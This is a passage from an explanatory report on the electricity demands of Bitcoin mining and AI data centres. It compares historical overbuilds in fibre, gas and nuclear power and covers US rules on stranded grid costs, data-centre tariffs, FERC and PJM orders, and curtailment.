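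The Bitcoin network drew an average of about 12.3 GW in 2022, so Kazakhstan's share was equivalent to 1.6 GW, roughly a tenth of the country's peak demand. China's ban had moved mining load to Kazakhstan's smaller grid, which had old power plants and could not add new ones in a few months. The extra load contributed to a power shortage, and the grid operator cut miners off in January 2022.

A software change can also end mining. Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, stopped using competitive guessing in September 2022. Its developers predicted that this would cut its electricity use by 99.5%, and outside analyses have supported that prediction. Some of its miners shut down and others switched to smaller currencies.

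Falling cryptocurrency prices bankrupted miners that had borrowed to expand. Core Scientific, one of the largest in the United States, filed for bankruptcy in December 2022. Bitcoin had lost most of its value, electricity had become more expensive, and Celsius, a failed cryptocurrency lender whose machines Core Scientific hosted, had not paid its power charges.

The current slump began more slowly. Mining difficulty fell by 19.9% and the network's computing power by about 12% from their peaks in late 2025 to July 2026, according to *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026). Some of the fall in computing power came from miners who switched their electricity to AI. Listed miners sold more than 32,000 bitcoins in the first quarter of 2026, more than in all of 2025. The price was still close to $60,000 in late November, according to *Bitcoin Price Today* (Ishtiaque, 2026), so the December crash is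 not yet fully reflected in mine closures.

### Miners who are paid to switch off

A cryptocurrency mine can stop within minutes and loses only the income from the time it is off. This makes it useful to a grid that is short of power, and in Texas miners can earn money from this flexibility. Some receive a fee for being ready to cut their use. Others buy electricity in advance at a fixed price and sell it back when the market price is higher.

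Suppose a mine has a contract for power at $40 per megawatt-hour. With Belov's newer machine, it earns about $59 per megawatt-hour by mining, a margin of $19. If the market price reaches $1,000 on a hot evening, the mine can sell the power instead at a margin of $960, so one hour of selling earns as much as about 50 hours of mining. In August 2023, during a heatwave, the Texas miner Riot Platforms earned $31.7 million in power credits, more than three times the value of the 333 bitcoins it mined that month.

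Supporters argue that a cryptocurrency mine that shuts down at peak demand uses power plants and lines that would otherwise stand idle, without adding to the peak. Critics object to miners profiting from emergencies that raise everyone else's costs. Shutting down a mine also only frees power that the grid would have had if the mine had never opened. Paying miners to shut down makes sense if it costs less than other reserves, such as batteries, and if the mine pays its share of the grid's costs during the rest of the year.

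The interruptions are usually short. The miners in the Cambridge survey reported cutting 888 gigawatt-hours of consumption in 2023, between 1% and 2% of their annual use.

An AI data centre has much less reason than a cryptocurrency miner to cut its power use voluntarily. The Cambridge report puts revenue from selling AI computing at $1,600 to $4,000 per megawatt-hour, so selling power would pay better than using it only if the market price of electricity rose above that. AI companies may still accept interruptions in return for an earlier grid connection, or because regulators require them.

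### How mining differs from AI

| | Bitcoin mine | AI data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Source of revenue | New coins and payment fees | Customers who use computing |
| Cost per MW | Up to $1.2 million | $40 million or more, including chips |
| Size | About 100 MW on average in the United States | 600 MW to 5 GW for the largest US projects |
| Length of contracts | None for the coins | Often five years or more |
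| Interruption | Can stop at any time | Training can pause; users notice if inference stops |
| Mobility | Machines need little more than a shed and cheap power | Needs fibre, advanced cooling and a large connection |
| Later use of the chips | Mining only | Other AI work and scientific computing |

The average size comes from the EIA, which found a combined maximum demand of 10.3 GW at 101 US mines.

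The biggest difference for a utility is how the two industries react to a fall in revenue. Electricity makes up more than 80% of a miner's running costs. At 5 cents per kWh, even the newer machine would lose money if its income fell by another 15%. For the 1 GW AI campus in the earlier example, the price of computing would have to fall by about 96% before it no longer covered the cost of power. In a crash, a utility could lose a mine's load within days, while an AI campus would probably keep running under a new owner.

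AI has no equivalent of the ceiling on total Bitcoin mining revenue. Extra accelerators can produce more answers, software or research, and total revenue can grow if customers want that output. Bitcoin's history is therefore weak evidence that AI's electricity use will level off. It is also weak evidence that AI demand will collapse, because no single market price determines what all AI companies earn.

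The comparison is more useful for planning. In December 2025, miners were asking to connect about 20 GW of load in Texas. The entire Bitcoin network was using about 22 GW at the time, so most of those mines could never have been profitable. Both industries can build faster than utilities can, and neither has to stay for the 40-year life of a power plant. Mines cost less to abandon than AI data centres, so miners are more likely to leave early.

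### Mines that become AI data centres

Core Scientific emerged from bankruptcy in 2024 and agreed to provide about 500 MW of data centre capacity to CoreWeave, the company that rents out AI computing. The Cambridge report puts the revenue at $8.7 billion over 12 years:

$8.7 billion / (12 years × 500 MW) = $1.45 million per MW a year

At today's income and 5 cents per kWh, the newer mining machine leaves about $77,000 per MW a year after electricity. The rent is about 19 times as much, but the miner has to build a very different facility to earn it. AI servers need fast networks, liquid cooling and backup systems, and they don't fit on shelves designed for mining machines. The Cambridge report cites an estimate of $9 million per MW for a building that houses a customer's AI servers. Repaying that over 12 years with a 10% return takes $1.32 million per MW a year, which is most of the rent.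 If CoreWeave pays for the electricity, $130,000 per MW a year is left for staff, repairs and profit.

A mine's grid connection is valuable mainly because it saves time. In the earlier example of a 100 MW AI site, a year's delay cost the developer $232 million in profit, or $2.3 million per MW. If taking over a mine let the developer open two years sooner, the connection could be worth up to $4.6 million per MW, nearly four times the cost of building the mine. That estimate assumes the developer keeps a fifth of its revenue as profit, and it would shrink quickly if waiting times fell.

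Buyers and miners are acting on the same reasoning. The data centre developer AiOnX paid $500 million for a major stake in the miner Genesis Digital Assets and plans to convert its sites (Amir, 2026, *A top data center provider is spending $500 million*). Bitfarms is leaving mining and becoming Keel Infrastructure. Its chief mining officer had concluded in 2023 that the company's power supplies were worth more than its machines (Tully, 2026, *Meet “Captain Keel,” the 37-year-old steering a Bitcoin miner*). Another miner, Hut 8, has AI contracts worth $26.6 billion.

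Conversion is still less common than these deals suggest. Only about 10% of the miners in Cambridge's latest survey had moved any power to AI, according to The Energy Mag. The miners named the capital required as the main obstacle. Some sites also lack fibre or water, and a mine beside a remote gas well may have no grid connection to sell.

Conversions of mines to AI data centres show that a utility can find a new customer for a substation if the original one fails, as long as connections are scarce. They can also make the grid's peak demand harder to meet. A 500 MW mine that switches off on the hottest evenings adds nothing to demand at those times. If an AI data centre takes over the connection and keeps running, the grid needs up to 500 MW more generating capacity, plus reserves, even though no new customer has joined the connection queue.

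## Fibre networks, gas plants and the electricity forecasts of 1999

A bitcoin mine costs little to abandon. Around 2000, American investors put far more money into fibre-optic cables and gas power plants to meet demand that came late or not at all. Some of the banks advising them believed a forecast that computers would soon use half the country's electricity.

### Half the grid within a decade

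In May 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that the internet used about 290 TWh a year, or 8% of US electricity, and that computing as a whole used 13%. They thought it reasonable to expect that half the grid would be powering the digital economy within a decade. Mills had written the underlying study for the Greening Earth Society, an offshoot of a coal industry association. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reproduces the article and the argument that followed.

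Jonathan Koomey and other researchers at Berkeley Lab checked the estimate item by item. In Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues (1999), *Memo to Skip Laitner of EPA*, they kept Mills's categories but corrected his assumptions, using measurements where they had them:

| | Mills (TWh) | Corrected (TWh) | Main correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainframes at large internet companies | 72 | 5.5 | 19 kW each with cooling, not 250 kW |
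| Web servers | 52 | 2.1 | Fewer servers, less power each |
| Telephone exchanges | 43 | 4.8 | Electricity per minute of calls, from a phone company |
| Office computers | 44 | 7.2 | 200 W each, not 1,000 W |
| Home computers | 31 | 5.0 | 200 W, and fewer hours online |
| Routers | 24 | 5.2 | 50 to 300 W each, not 1,000 W |
| Manufacturing | 29 | 6.0 | 300 kWh per computer, a fifth of Mills's figure |
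| Total | 295 | 36 | |

Some of the errors multiplied one another. For web servers, Mills had calculated:

4 million × 1.5 kW × 8,760 hours = 52.6 TWh

His source had counted websites, and one server can host dozens of them. With five sites per server and a more realistic 0.3 kW each, the result is:

0.8 million × 0.3 kW × 8,760 hours = 2.1 TWh

Mills defended his figure of 1,000 W for a computer by saying that 12 hours a week at that power was equivalent to running a 200 to 300 W machine for 50 hours. Koomey and colleagues answered that the extra hours weren't internet use, which he had set out to measure. After Mills repeated his figures to Congress, Koomey (2000), in *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'*, put all office, telephone and network equipment at about 3% of US electricity. He also noted that growth in electricity sales had slowed from 2.6% a year in 1985–1995 to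 2.1% since then, while the internet was spreading.

The forecast that computing would use half of all electricity within the next decade failed an even simpler test. Koomey, Calwell and colleagues (2002) calculated in *Sorry, Wrong Number* that if total demand grew by 3.5% a year, computing would have to add 180 TWh every year for 11 years to reach half of it, and all other uses combined would have to shrink by more than 15%. In 2024, all US data centres together used only slightly more than 180 TWh.

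George W. Bush still used the 8% figure in a campaign speech on energy, according to Interactive Week, and researchers at five investment banks relied on the forecast. It is unclear how much investment the forecast influenced. Koomey and colleagues knew of one maker of generating equipment that considered changing its strategy but became more cautious after seeing measured data. Trellis reports that data centres used about 2% of US electricity by 2010.

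### Why data centre use stayed flat, then nearly tripled

US data centres' electricity use roughly doubled between 2000 and 2005, then grew very little from about 2010. *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports that it was still about 60 TWh a year in 2014–2016. The amount of computing kept growing. *Data centers are more energy efficient than ever* (Hölzle, 2020) cites a worldwide study in which it rose by about 550% between 2010 and 2018. Northwestern University's *Data Centers Use Less Energy Than You Think* (2020) reports from the same study that energy use stayed roughly flat. Data centres were therefore doing 6.5 times as much computing with about the same amount of electricity, or using about 85% less for each unit of computing.

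Much of the saving came from moving work from companies' own server rooms to large shared data centres. Suppose a company has ten servers that each draw 300 W when idle and 500 W at full load, and uses 10% of their capacity. Together they draw 3.2 kW. Two of these servers running at 50% of capacity can do the same work on 0.8 kW. If the move also lowers the PUE from 2.0 to 1.2, the total falls by 85%, from 6.4 kW to 0.96 kW.

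A company can make that move only once, because a server already running at half its capacity can at most double its work. Chips kept improving, but from 2017 data centres also installed large numbers of AI accelerators, which draw far more power than ordinary servers. Consumption reached 76 TWh in 2018 and 176 TWh in 2023. In 2016 Berkeley Lab itself had wrongly projected that use would stay flat until 2020. Eric Masanet, who led the worldwide study, did warn in 2020 that use might rise sharply later in the decade.

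Koomey also co-wrote the report that found this growth. The report counted equipment, the same basic method that had cut Mills's estimate by 88%. The latest report to use this method, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), estimates that US data centres used 192 TWh in 2024 and projects 649 TWh for 2030, about 50% more than the IEA expects. The mistakes of 1999 are therefore a reason to distrust forecasts that extend a growth rate without counting the machines it would take, but not to doubt that data centres now use a lot of electricity. In *New report out today* (2026), Koomey still warns regulators about a long-standing tendency to overestimate computing's energy use.

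### The fibre boom

Telecommunications companies made a similar mistake about internet traffic, and spent heavily because of it. In the late 1990s many believed that traffic was doubling every hundred days. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko (2010) traces the claim through a 1998 US Commerce Department paper to the network company UUNET. His *Internet growth myths* says that traffic did double every three or four months in 1995 and 1996, but that growth then slowed to a doubling about once a year.

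Over four years, doubling every hundred days multiplies traffic by about 25,000, and doubling every year multiplies it by 16. Even 16 was too high for the long-distance network as a whole, because the internet was only a small part of it. The shares and growth rates below are from Odlyzko, in *What caused the telecom crash*:

| | Share of bandwidth, end of 1997 | Growth per year | Bandwidth after four years (1997 total = 100) |
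|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 10% | 100% | 160 |
| Private data lines | 45% | 40% | 173 |
| Voice calls | 45% | 10% | 66 |
| Total | 100% | | 399 |

Demand therefore grew about fourfold by the end of 2001. Over the same period, companies laid enough cable to increase the miles of long-distance fibre fivefold, and better equipment let each fibre carry 100 times as much. Potential capacity grew 500-fold, 125 times as much as demand. If all traffic had then doubled every year, closing that gap would have taken another seven years.

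In June 2001 Deseret News reported that companies had spent $35 billion in two years on 100 million miles of fibre, of which only 5% was in use. That percentage overstates the waste. The spending works out to $350 per mile of fibre, and a cable holds many fibres, so adding spare ones costs little once a company has paid for the trench. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* notes that carriers deliberately left plenty of room for growth.

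Prices still collapsed. A ten-year contract for a line carrying nearly 600 calls cost $12 million in 1999 and $1.8 million in 2001. Companies that had borrowed against the old prices couldn't repay. A witness told the House Financial Services Committee that telecommunications companies had raised more than $2 trillion from banks and bondholders since 1996, though that total covers far more than fibre and includes money they had since repaid. InternetNews' *Railroad Shakeout A Precedent For Telecom Companies* put the debt still outstanding at $650 billion. Global Crossing and 360networks went bankrupt, and so did WorldCom, which owned UUNET.

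Global Crossing correctly expected traffic to double each year, but it also expected rivals to struggle to get undersea fibre, cable-laying ships and permits. They didn't, and many of them were building for growth of 1,000% a year. Odlyzko, who advised on some of the lawsuits, explained this in 2023 in a mailing-list discussion started by Täht, *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*. An AI company that forecasts its own customers' demand correctly could fail in the same way if its competitors build too much.

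Shareholders and lenders bore most of the loss, along with equipment makers and their workers. Customers gained from lower prices, and the industry's total revenue from services kept rising through the crash. Later internet companies got cheap capacity, but they may have used less of the original fibre than people often suppose. Odlyzko's impression is that much of it never carried any traffic, because better fibre came on the market. Carriers had often buried four conduits and filled only one, and some later pulled the new fibre through the empty ones. He would like firmer data on this. If he is right, the conduits were the longest-lasting part of the investment.

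### The merchant gas boom

A merchant power plant sells into the wholesale market and has no ratepayers who must cover its costs. Such plants multiplied after many US states separated generation from local delivery in the 1990s. Wholesale prices were high, gas was cheap and banks were willing to lend. Developers and utilities added roughly 200 GW of gas capacity between 1999 and 2004, equal to about a quarter of total US generating capacity in 1999. Mirant, spun off from the utility Southern, planned to own or control 30 GW by 2004, according to a newspaper report that Koomey and colleagues quote.

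The new plants then had to compete with one another for too few customers. The price of gas also rose from less than $3 per million Btu in 1999 to more than $8 in 2005, so coal plants could often undercut the gas plants. By 2005 the country's combined-cycle gas plants were running at only about 35% of their full capacity.

Low output can bankrupt the owner of a plant built with borrowed money. Suppose a 500 MW plant cost $300 million and its investors want a 10% return over 20 years. It has to earn about $35 million a year above its fuel costs. If it runs at 80% of capacity, as its owner planned, it needs a margin of $10 per megawatt-hour over fuel. At 35%, it needs $23, in a market where surplus plants are pushing the price down towards the cost of fuel.

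NRG Energy and Mirant filed for bankruptcy in 2003. Calpine, which had built one of the largest fleets of gas plants, filed in December 2005 with about $22 billion of debt. Shareholders lost most or all of their money, and many lenders had to accept shares in the reorganised companies instead of repayment. Most customers in these markets paid nothing towards the losses, and the surplus helped hold down the price of capacity.

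The plants remained after their owners went bankrupt. When shale drilling made gas cheap again after 2008, they replaced much of the output of ageing coal plants, and by 2015 combined-cycle plants were running at about 56% of capacity. In January 2025 Constellation, the largest US owner of nuclear plants, agreed to buy Calpine for $16.4 billion plus its debt, but little of that money went to those who had paid for the plants in 2000.

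### Reactors that never opened

Nuclear overbuilding in the 1970s and 1980s was different because regulated and public utilities did most of it. US electricity demand had grown by about 7% a year for two decades, doubling every ten years, and utilities ordered reactors expecting this to continue. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, describes the error as "assumption drag", a failure to update forecasts as economic growth slowed and industry changed. If a utility with 100 GW of demand plans for growth of 7% a year and gets 3%, after ten years it has prepared for 197 GW but needs only 134 GW.

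A reactor could take ten years or more to build, so many were half finished when the slowdown came. Utilities cancelled more than 100 reactors. State commissions let utilities recover much of the cost from ratepayers, though some commissions refused to pass on spending they judged imprudent. Public Service Company of New Hampshire went bankrupt in 1988 because of the cost of its Seabrook plant.

The Washington Public Power Supply System, a group of public utilities in the Pacific Northwest, began building five reactors, and their estimated cost rose to about $24 billion. It stopped work on two of them, Plants 4 and 5, in 1982. Eighty-eight utilities had promised to pay for those two plants whether or not they ever ran, but in 1983 the state's supreme court ruled that the Washington utilities had no authority to do so. The Supply System defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds, the largest US municipal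 default until then, and bondholders later recovered only part of their money.

Plants 1 and 3 never opened either, but their bondholders were paid because the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that sells hydropower across the region, had backed most of that debt. Its customers paid for the two unfinished plants for decades. The organisation had made the same mistake about demand in both cases, and whether investors or customers paid for it depended on the contracts. Only Plant 2 was completed, and it still runs.

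### Which parts of the AI build-out would keep their value

Fibre routes and gas plants could wait for demand, but most of the money in an AI data centre goes on equipment that cannot. Smith and colleagues assume that AI accelerators last five years, with a range of 4 to 5.5. The lives of the other assets below are typical planning figures:

| | Useful life | Use if AI demand is late | Who carries most of the risk |
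|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | about 5 years | Cheaper computing, for as long as they last | Technology companies, their lenders and suppliers |
| Buildings | 20 years or more | Other computing tenants | Landlords, lenders and companies that guaranteed the value |
| Power lines and substations | 40 years or more | Other customers nearby | Mostly ratepayers |
| Gas plants | about 40 years | Selling to the grid | Investors in a market, ratepayers under regulation |

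If the demand for a 1 GW campus arrived five years late, the $29 billion of computing equipment from the earlier example would be worn out or obsolete before anyone needed it. With costs spread evenly over each asset's life, the building would lose a quarter of its life, worth about $4 billion, and a 1 GW gas plant that cost $2 billion would lose an eighth, or $250 million.

On these figures, investors would lose more than 100 times as much on the campus as on the gas plant. But if a regulated utility had built the gas plant, its customers would also owe a return on the unpaid balance. At 7%, they would pay about $900 million over the five years, less whatever the plant earned by selling power. That is small compared with the investors' loss, but households have no share in the profits if AI succeeds.

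Chips are unlikely to become a cheap resource for later users, as fibre is supposed to have done, because they have little value left after five years. The closest equivalent to the fibre networks' empty conduit is a site's grid connection, which has already made old bitcoin mines valuable to AI developers.

Whether a company survived would depend on its debt, as it did for Global Crossing and Calpine, so neoclouds, which rely more on debt, are more at risk than hyperscalers. An asset can survive its owner's bankruptcy, but a two-year reorganisation would use up two-fifths of a chip's life, compared with a twentieth of a gas plant's.

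Gas plants have the best record of being put to another use, but their recovery after 2008 depended on cheap gas and a large supply of coal power to replace. Huber and Mills put coal's share of US generation at 56% in 1999, and it is now about a sixth. Surplus gas plants in the 2030s would have less coal power to replace and would compete with solar farms and batteries, which barely existed in 2005.

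The usefulness of a surplus power line depends most on its location. In 2001 a surplus of long-distance fibre did nothing to relieve the shortage of fibre connecting homes and offices to it. Utilities will probably find another customer for a new substation in Northern Virginia, but may not for one built for a single rural campus. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026) notes that forecasting too little demand raises the risk of blackouts, so utilities can't wait until they are certain. They can ask a data centre to pay for its line whether or not it uses it, though a similar promise from 88 utilities to the holders of the Supply System's bonds failed in court.

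## Rules on who pays and whose power is cut first

A utility that builds a power plant or line for a data centre takes a large risk on one customer. If that customer uses less power than it requested, or leaves early, the plant or line can become a stranded asset, losing its income before it is paid off. Since 2025, American utilities and regulators have been writing rules on who covers the loss. They are also deciding which customers lose power first in a shortage.

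### A 500 MW customer that takes 200 MW

Suppose a regulated utility spends $1 billion on a gas plant and $200 million on lines and substations for a 500 MW data centre. It recovers the money over 40 years and earns a 7% return on the unpaid balance. In the first year it needs:

$1,200 million / 40 + 7% × $1,200 million = $114 million

That is $228,000 per MW. If the data centre uses only 200 MW and pays in proportion, it contributes $45.6 million. The utility's other customers, who were paying $1.3 billion a year, have to cover the remaining $68.4 million, which raises their bills by 5.3%.

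A minimum payment shrinks the gap. If the contract requires the data centre to pay for at least 85% of the power it requested, it pays $96.9 million for 425 MW even if it uses less. Other customers' bills then rise by 1.3%.

If the data centre uses its full 500 MW but closes after six years, the utility will have recovered $180 million and still have $1,020 million to collect. In the seventh year, that costs other customers $101.4 million, which raises their bills by 7.8%, or about $13 a month for a household that pays $165.

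An exit fee makes the departing customer pay part of the balance. A fee equal to three years' minimum payments would be $253 million. But if the data centre belongs to a company with no other assets, the utility may never collect the fee. Utilities therefore also ask for collateral, such as cash or a bank guarantee, which they can claim if the customer fails to pay.

| Data centre leaves after six years | Balance left for other customers | Rise in their bills |
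|---|---|---|
| No protection | $1,020 million | 7.8% |
| Exit fee unpaid, $100 million of collateral | $920 million | 7.0% |
| Exit fee of $253 million paid | $767 million | 5.9% |
| Full balance due on leaving | none | none |

The utility could reduce any of these increases by selling the plant's output or finding a new customer for the site.

Even a data centre that completes a 12-year contract leaves $840 million unpaid, because the plant and lines last much longer. The utility could avoid this by charging the whole cost over 12 years, which would raise the first-year payment from $228,000 to $368,000 per MW. The extra $140,000 is about 1.2% of the $11.6 million per MW that Microsoft pays Nebius each year for AI computing.

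### Tariffs for data centres

AEP Ohio, which owns power lines but no power plants, stopped accepting new data centres in central Ohio in March 2023 because they were asking for more power than its network could carry. In July 2025 the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio approved a separate tariff (a published set of prices and terms) for new data centres larger than 25 MW. These data centres must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they request for up to 12 years, including a four-year period while their demand builds up. They must also prove they can afford these payments, and they owe an exit fee if they cancel.

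After the tariff took effect, AEP Ohio's queue fell from more than 30 GW to about 13 GW. This drop of roughly 57% is close to the 59% of requested power that ERCOT's screening removed in Texas. Some of the missing 17 GW may have been projects that weren't speculative, whose developers went to another utility or chose to build their own gas plants. But a developer with a tenant and financing had little reason to give up its place over a payment this small compared with its revenue.

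Other utilities have adopted similar terms:

| | Applies to | Length of contract | Minimum payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEP Ohio | Data centres over 25 MW | Up to 12 years | 85% |
| Indiana Michigan Power | Sites of 70 MW or more | 12 years, after up to 5 years of growth | 80% |
| Dominion, Virginia (from 2027) | Large, steady loads of 25 MW or more | 14 years | 85% for lines, 60% for power plants |

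The Ohio tariff covers only the cost of the network. AEP Ohio's customers get their electricity through PJM's market, so they still pay more when data centres push up the capacity price. Dominion's tariff also covers the cost of the company's power plants, although the 60% minimum leaves a bigger share of that cost unprotected.

Some utilities negotiate with each data centre instead. Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026) describes an agreement on grid upgrades between Amazon and the Pennsylvania utility PECO, and five between Commonwealth Edison and developers in Illinois. Such agreements typically include a revenue commitment, a payment if revenue falls short, and a termination fee. The financial security often covers about ten years of service. Judy Chang, a member of FERC, warned that individually negotiated agreements might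 not protect other customers well enough.

### Texas Senate Bill 6 and other state laws

Texas Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, covers payment and emergencies. It applies mainly to new loads of 75 MW or more. A developer must pay at least $100,000 for the initial grid study, prove that it controls the site, and disclose any similar request in Texas that could lead it to change or withdraw its current request. The disclosure rule targets developers who file several requests for one data centre.

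The law also requires large loads to contribute to the cost of connecting them. It left the details to the state regulator and told it to review how Texas divides transmission costs among customers. The security of $50,000 per MW for ERCOT's first batch study would be $25 million for the 500 MW data centre in the example, only 2.5% of the $1,020 million balance.

A Texas law allows ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, to tell large data centres in an emergency to switch to their backup generators or reduce their demand before it cuts off ordinary customers. Large loads connected after 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility disconnect them remotely. The law also created a voluntary programme that pays large customers to reduce demand with at least a day's notice. A developer that wants to take power directly from an existing power plant needs the regulator's approval, because the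 arrangement could leave less power for everyone else.

Arshad reports that some other states now require data centres to bring their own power, and that Delaware became the first to do so in August 2026. How much this helps depends on whether the supply is new and can run when demand peaks, as Ireland's rule on generators and batteries is meant to ensure.

### FERC's orders to the grid operators

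States set the rates that customers pay, but power lines and wholesale markets cross state borders. In October 2025 the US Energy Secretary asked FERC to speed up grid connections for large power users and asserted that FERC had authority over them, according to the law firm White & Case. Many states believe that authority belongs to them.

FERC (2026) responded on 18 June by ordering all six regional grid operators it regulates, including PJM, to show that their rules were fair or propose better ones. FERC stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted, but put the operators on a "short leash", according to Sorg and Paullin (2026), in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*. Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would dictate the solutions if the operators failed to find them, as Howland (2026) reports in *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection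 decision*.

The order to PJM suggests treating a new customer of 50 MW or more as a large load. Akin Gump's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection to Revise Tariff to Expedite Data Center Development* (2026) sets out the main changes that FERC wanted PJM to adopt or explain why it didn't need:

- an application fee that developers cannot get back, and financial commitments that grow as the study advances
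- disclosure of similar requests for the same project
- a completed study within 60 to 90 days
- a contract in which the data centre covers the cost of its grid upgrades even if it never opens or uses less power than planned
- cheaper or earlier transmission service for customers willing to limit their use

The fourth change matters most for stranded costs. FERC suggested basing the minimum payment on the megawatts a customer requests, as AEP Ohio does, and securing it with collateral. It also wanted PJM to publish searchable data on the upgrades that large loads require.

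Ratepayer advocates from five states objected that the order didn't settle how customers should share the cost of upgrades to the wider network (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). This matters because a contract can make a data centre pay for its own substation while all customers pay for a $500 million regional line. The line may serve several data centres and some existing customers, so engineers and lawyers can argue for years about who made it necessary.

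### PJM's emergency purchase

PJM's plan to buy extra capacity applies the same principle to power plants. It followed a joint statement in January 2026 by the White House and the governors of PJM's 13 states. In its original filing of 31 July, as described by the American Public Power Association, PJM aimed to fill the 6,831 MW shortfall from the latest auction with contracts of up to 15 years. Its ordinary auctions buy capacity for one year at a time, which gives lenders little assurance about a plant's income after that year.

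PJM is willing to pay an average of up to $555 per megawatt-day. If it bought the full amount at that price:

6,831 MW × $555 × 365 days = $1.38 billion a year

Over 15 years that comes to $20.8 billion. If the purchase shrinks to 630 MW, the lowest estimate Howland reports, the total falls to $1.9 billion.

FERC largely accepted the plan on 29 September but suspended it for five months, mainly because of concerns about who would pay. PJM had intended to start taking offers the next day. FERC's chair called the situation a "mess" (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*).

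PJM (2026) filed an amended version on 29 October. PJM would take offers from 1 to 28 March 2027, set the final amount on 28 April and announce the results on 10 May. It would divide the cost among areas according to the growth in their large loads between the summer of 2026 and the 2028/29 delivery year. Companies that supply electricity would have to post collateral, and would keep paying if they left PJM. Any qualifying supply that data centres arrange privately would reduce the amount PJM buys.

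Under the amended plan, PJM still doesn't bill data centres directly. It charges the companies that supply electricity to customers in each area, and state regulators influence how those companies pass the charge on. A supplier whose share is 100 MW at $555 per megawatt-day would owe $20.3 million a year, which it could bill to one data centre or spread over half a million households at about $41 each. PJM says the plan depends on states protecting their retail customers (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*).

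The contracts also differ in length. A power plant can get 15 years of payments, but a data centre under AEP Ohio's tariff may have committed to only 12. If the data centre leaves after 12 years, someone else has to pay for the last three.

Charging for growth also gives utilities more reason to turn away weak requests, because a high forecast would now bring their area a larger bill. This may be one reason they lowered their forecasts in autumn 2026, though stricter vetting could also explain it. If utilities become too cautious, PJM could buy too little capacity.

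### Whose power is cut first

If new power plants don't come online in time, the remaining option is curtailment, which means temporarily cutting a customer's use of grid power. In January 2026, PJM's board proposed that projects larger than 50 MW connect faster if they brought their own generation and face curtailment if they relied on the grid, according to Energy Central's *PJM board calls for backstop auction in data center interconnection plan*. By August, this had become a formal plan, described in Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers*.

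On 9 October FERC rejected most of PJM's plan for connecting large loads, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and might discriminate between customers (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). FERC kept only two small parts, according to *Strike Two* (Marcellus Drilling News, 2026).

PJM argued that new data centres were causing the shortage, so they should bear the consequences. The objection is that 100 MW used by a new data centre on a cold morning strains the grid no more than 100 MW used by an old factory, and federal law doesn't allow grid operators to treat similar customers differently without a good reason. States and local utilities, rather than grid operators, have also traditionally decided which retail customers to switch off.

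The decision leaves the question largely to the states, according to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026). This is awkward for PJM because one shortage can affect all 13 states, and each has its own rules. If Virginia protected its data centres and Ohio cut power to its own, Ohio's customers would be helping to supply Virginia's. Texas could act alone because the state, not FERC, oversees ERCOT. RTO Insider reports that FERC also denied a complaint from PJM's market monitor, which wanted PJM to be able to reject large loads it could not serve reliably.

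PJM still has emergency options. In September 2026 the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026) order let PJM call on backup generators as a last resort around the most severe stage of an emergency. But such orders are temporary, so a developer can't plan a data centre around them.

### The November filings

PJM and other grid operators answered the June orders on 16 November. *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026) describes five separate plans. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that the proposals outside PJM focused on flexible loads, rules for customers that bring their own capacity, and clearer costs.

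PJM (2026) proposes to study new power plants and large loads together, cutting the expected time from two years to one. Developers would get a quick first estimate, then have to make stricter financial commitments earlier than they do now. PJM would give states a breakdown of the transmission costs that data centres cause, so that states could bill the data centres. It asked FERC to decide within 120 days, by mid-March 2027.

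Miller (2026), in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, argues that the combined "mega queue" would slow both new generation and new connections. Miller works for the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, whose members want connections quickly, but the concern is reasonable because when a large data centre withdraws from a joint study, the upgrades that a nearby power plant needs can change too. Joint study may also reduce the need for new lines, since a plant and a data centre on the same part of the grid may need fewer than either would alone. PJM's one-year figure is a projection, and nobody will know whether PJM can meet it until the first group has completed the process.

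### How a flexible connection works

A customer with firm service can use its full connection at any hour, so the grid must have enough lines and power plants to supply it at peak demand. A customer with non-firm service gets power only when the grid has spare capacity.

Suppose a line can carry 1,000 MW and its existing customers use up to 950 MW. A new 250 MW data centre would need a bigger line for firm service. But if the existing customers use more than 750 MW in only 100 hours a year, the data centre could run at full power for the other 8,660 hours. During the 100 hours it would have to reduce its use or run on its own generators or batteries.

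A data centre can use non-firm service permanently or only until grid upgrades are finished. In June 2026 FERC approved a service in the Southwest Power Pool, the grid operator for a group of central states, that lets large loads take interruptible power for up to seven years while the utility builds the upgrades they need. Interim service in PJM similarly avoids the wait for every upgrade, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*. In December 2025 FERC ordered PJM to offer this service to data centres built beside power plants, and in June 2026 it settled many of the terms, according to Troutman Energy Report (2026).

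PJM must also let such data centres reserve only the grid power they need. For example, a 500 MW site with a 400 MW plant could pay for 100 MW of firm service. JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads* explains that if the site chose non-firm service, it would pay no charge for generation capacity, because PJM wouldn't plan to serve it during a shortage. The site needs controls that enforce its limit on grid power. Without them, if its own plant failed, it could suddenly draw 400 MW that PJM had not planned to supply.

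### The Duke University estimate

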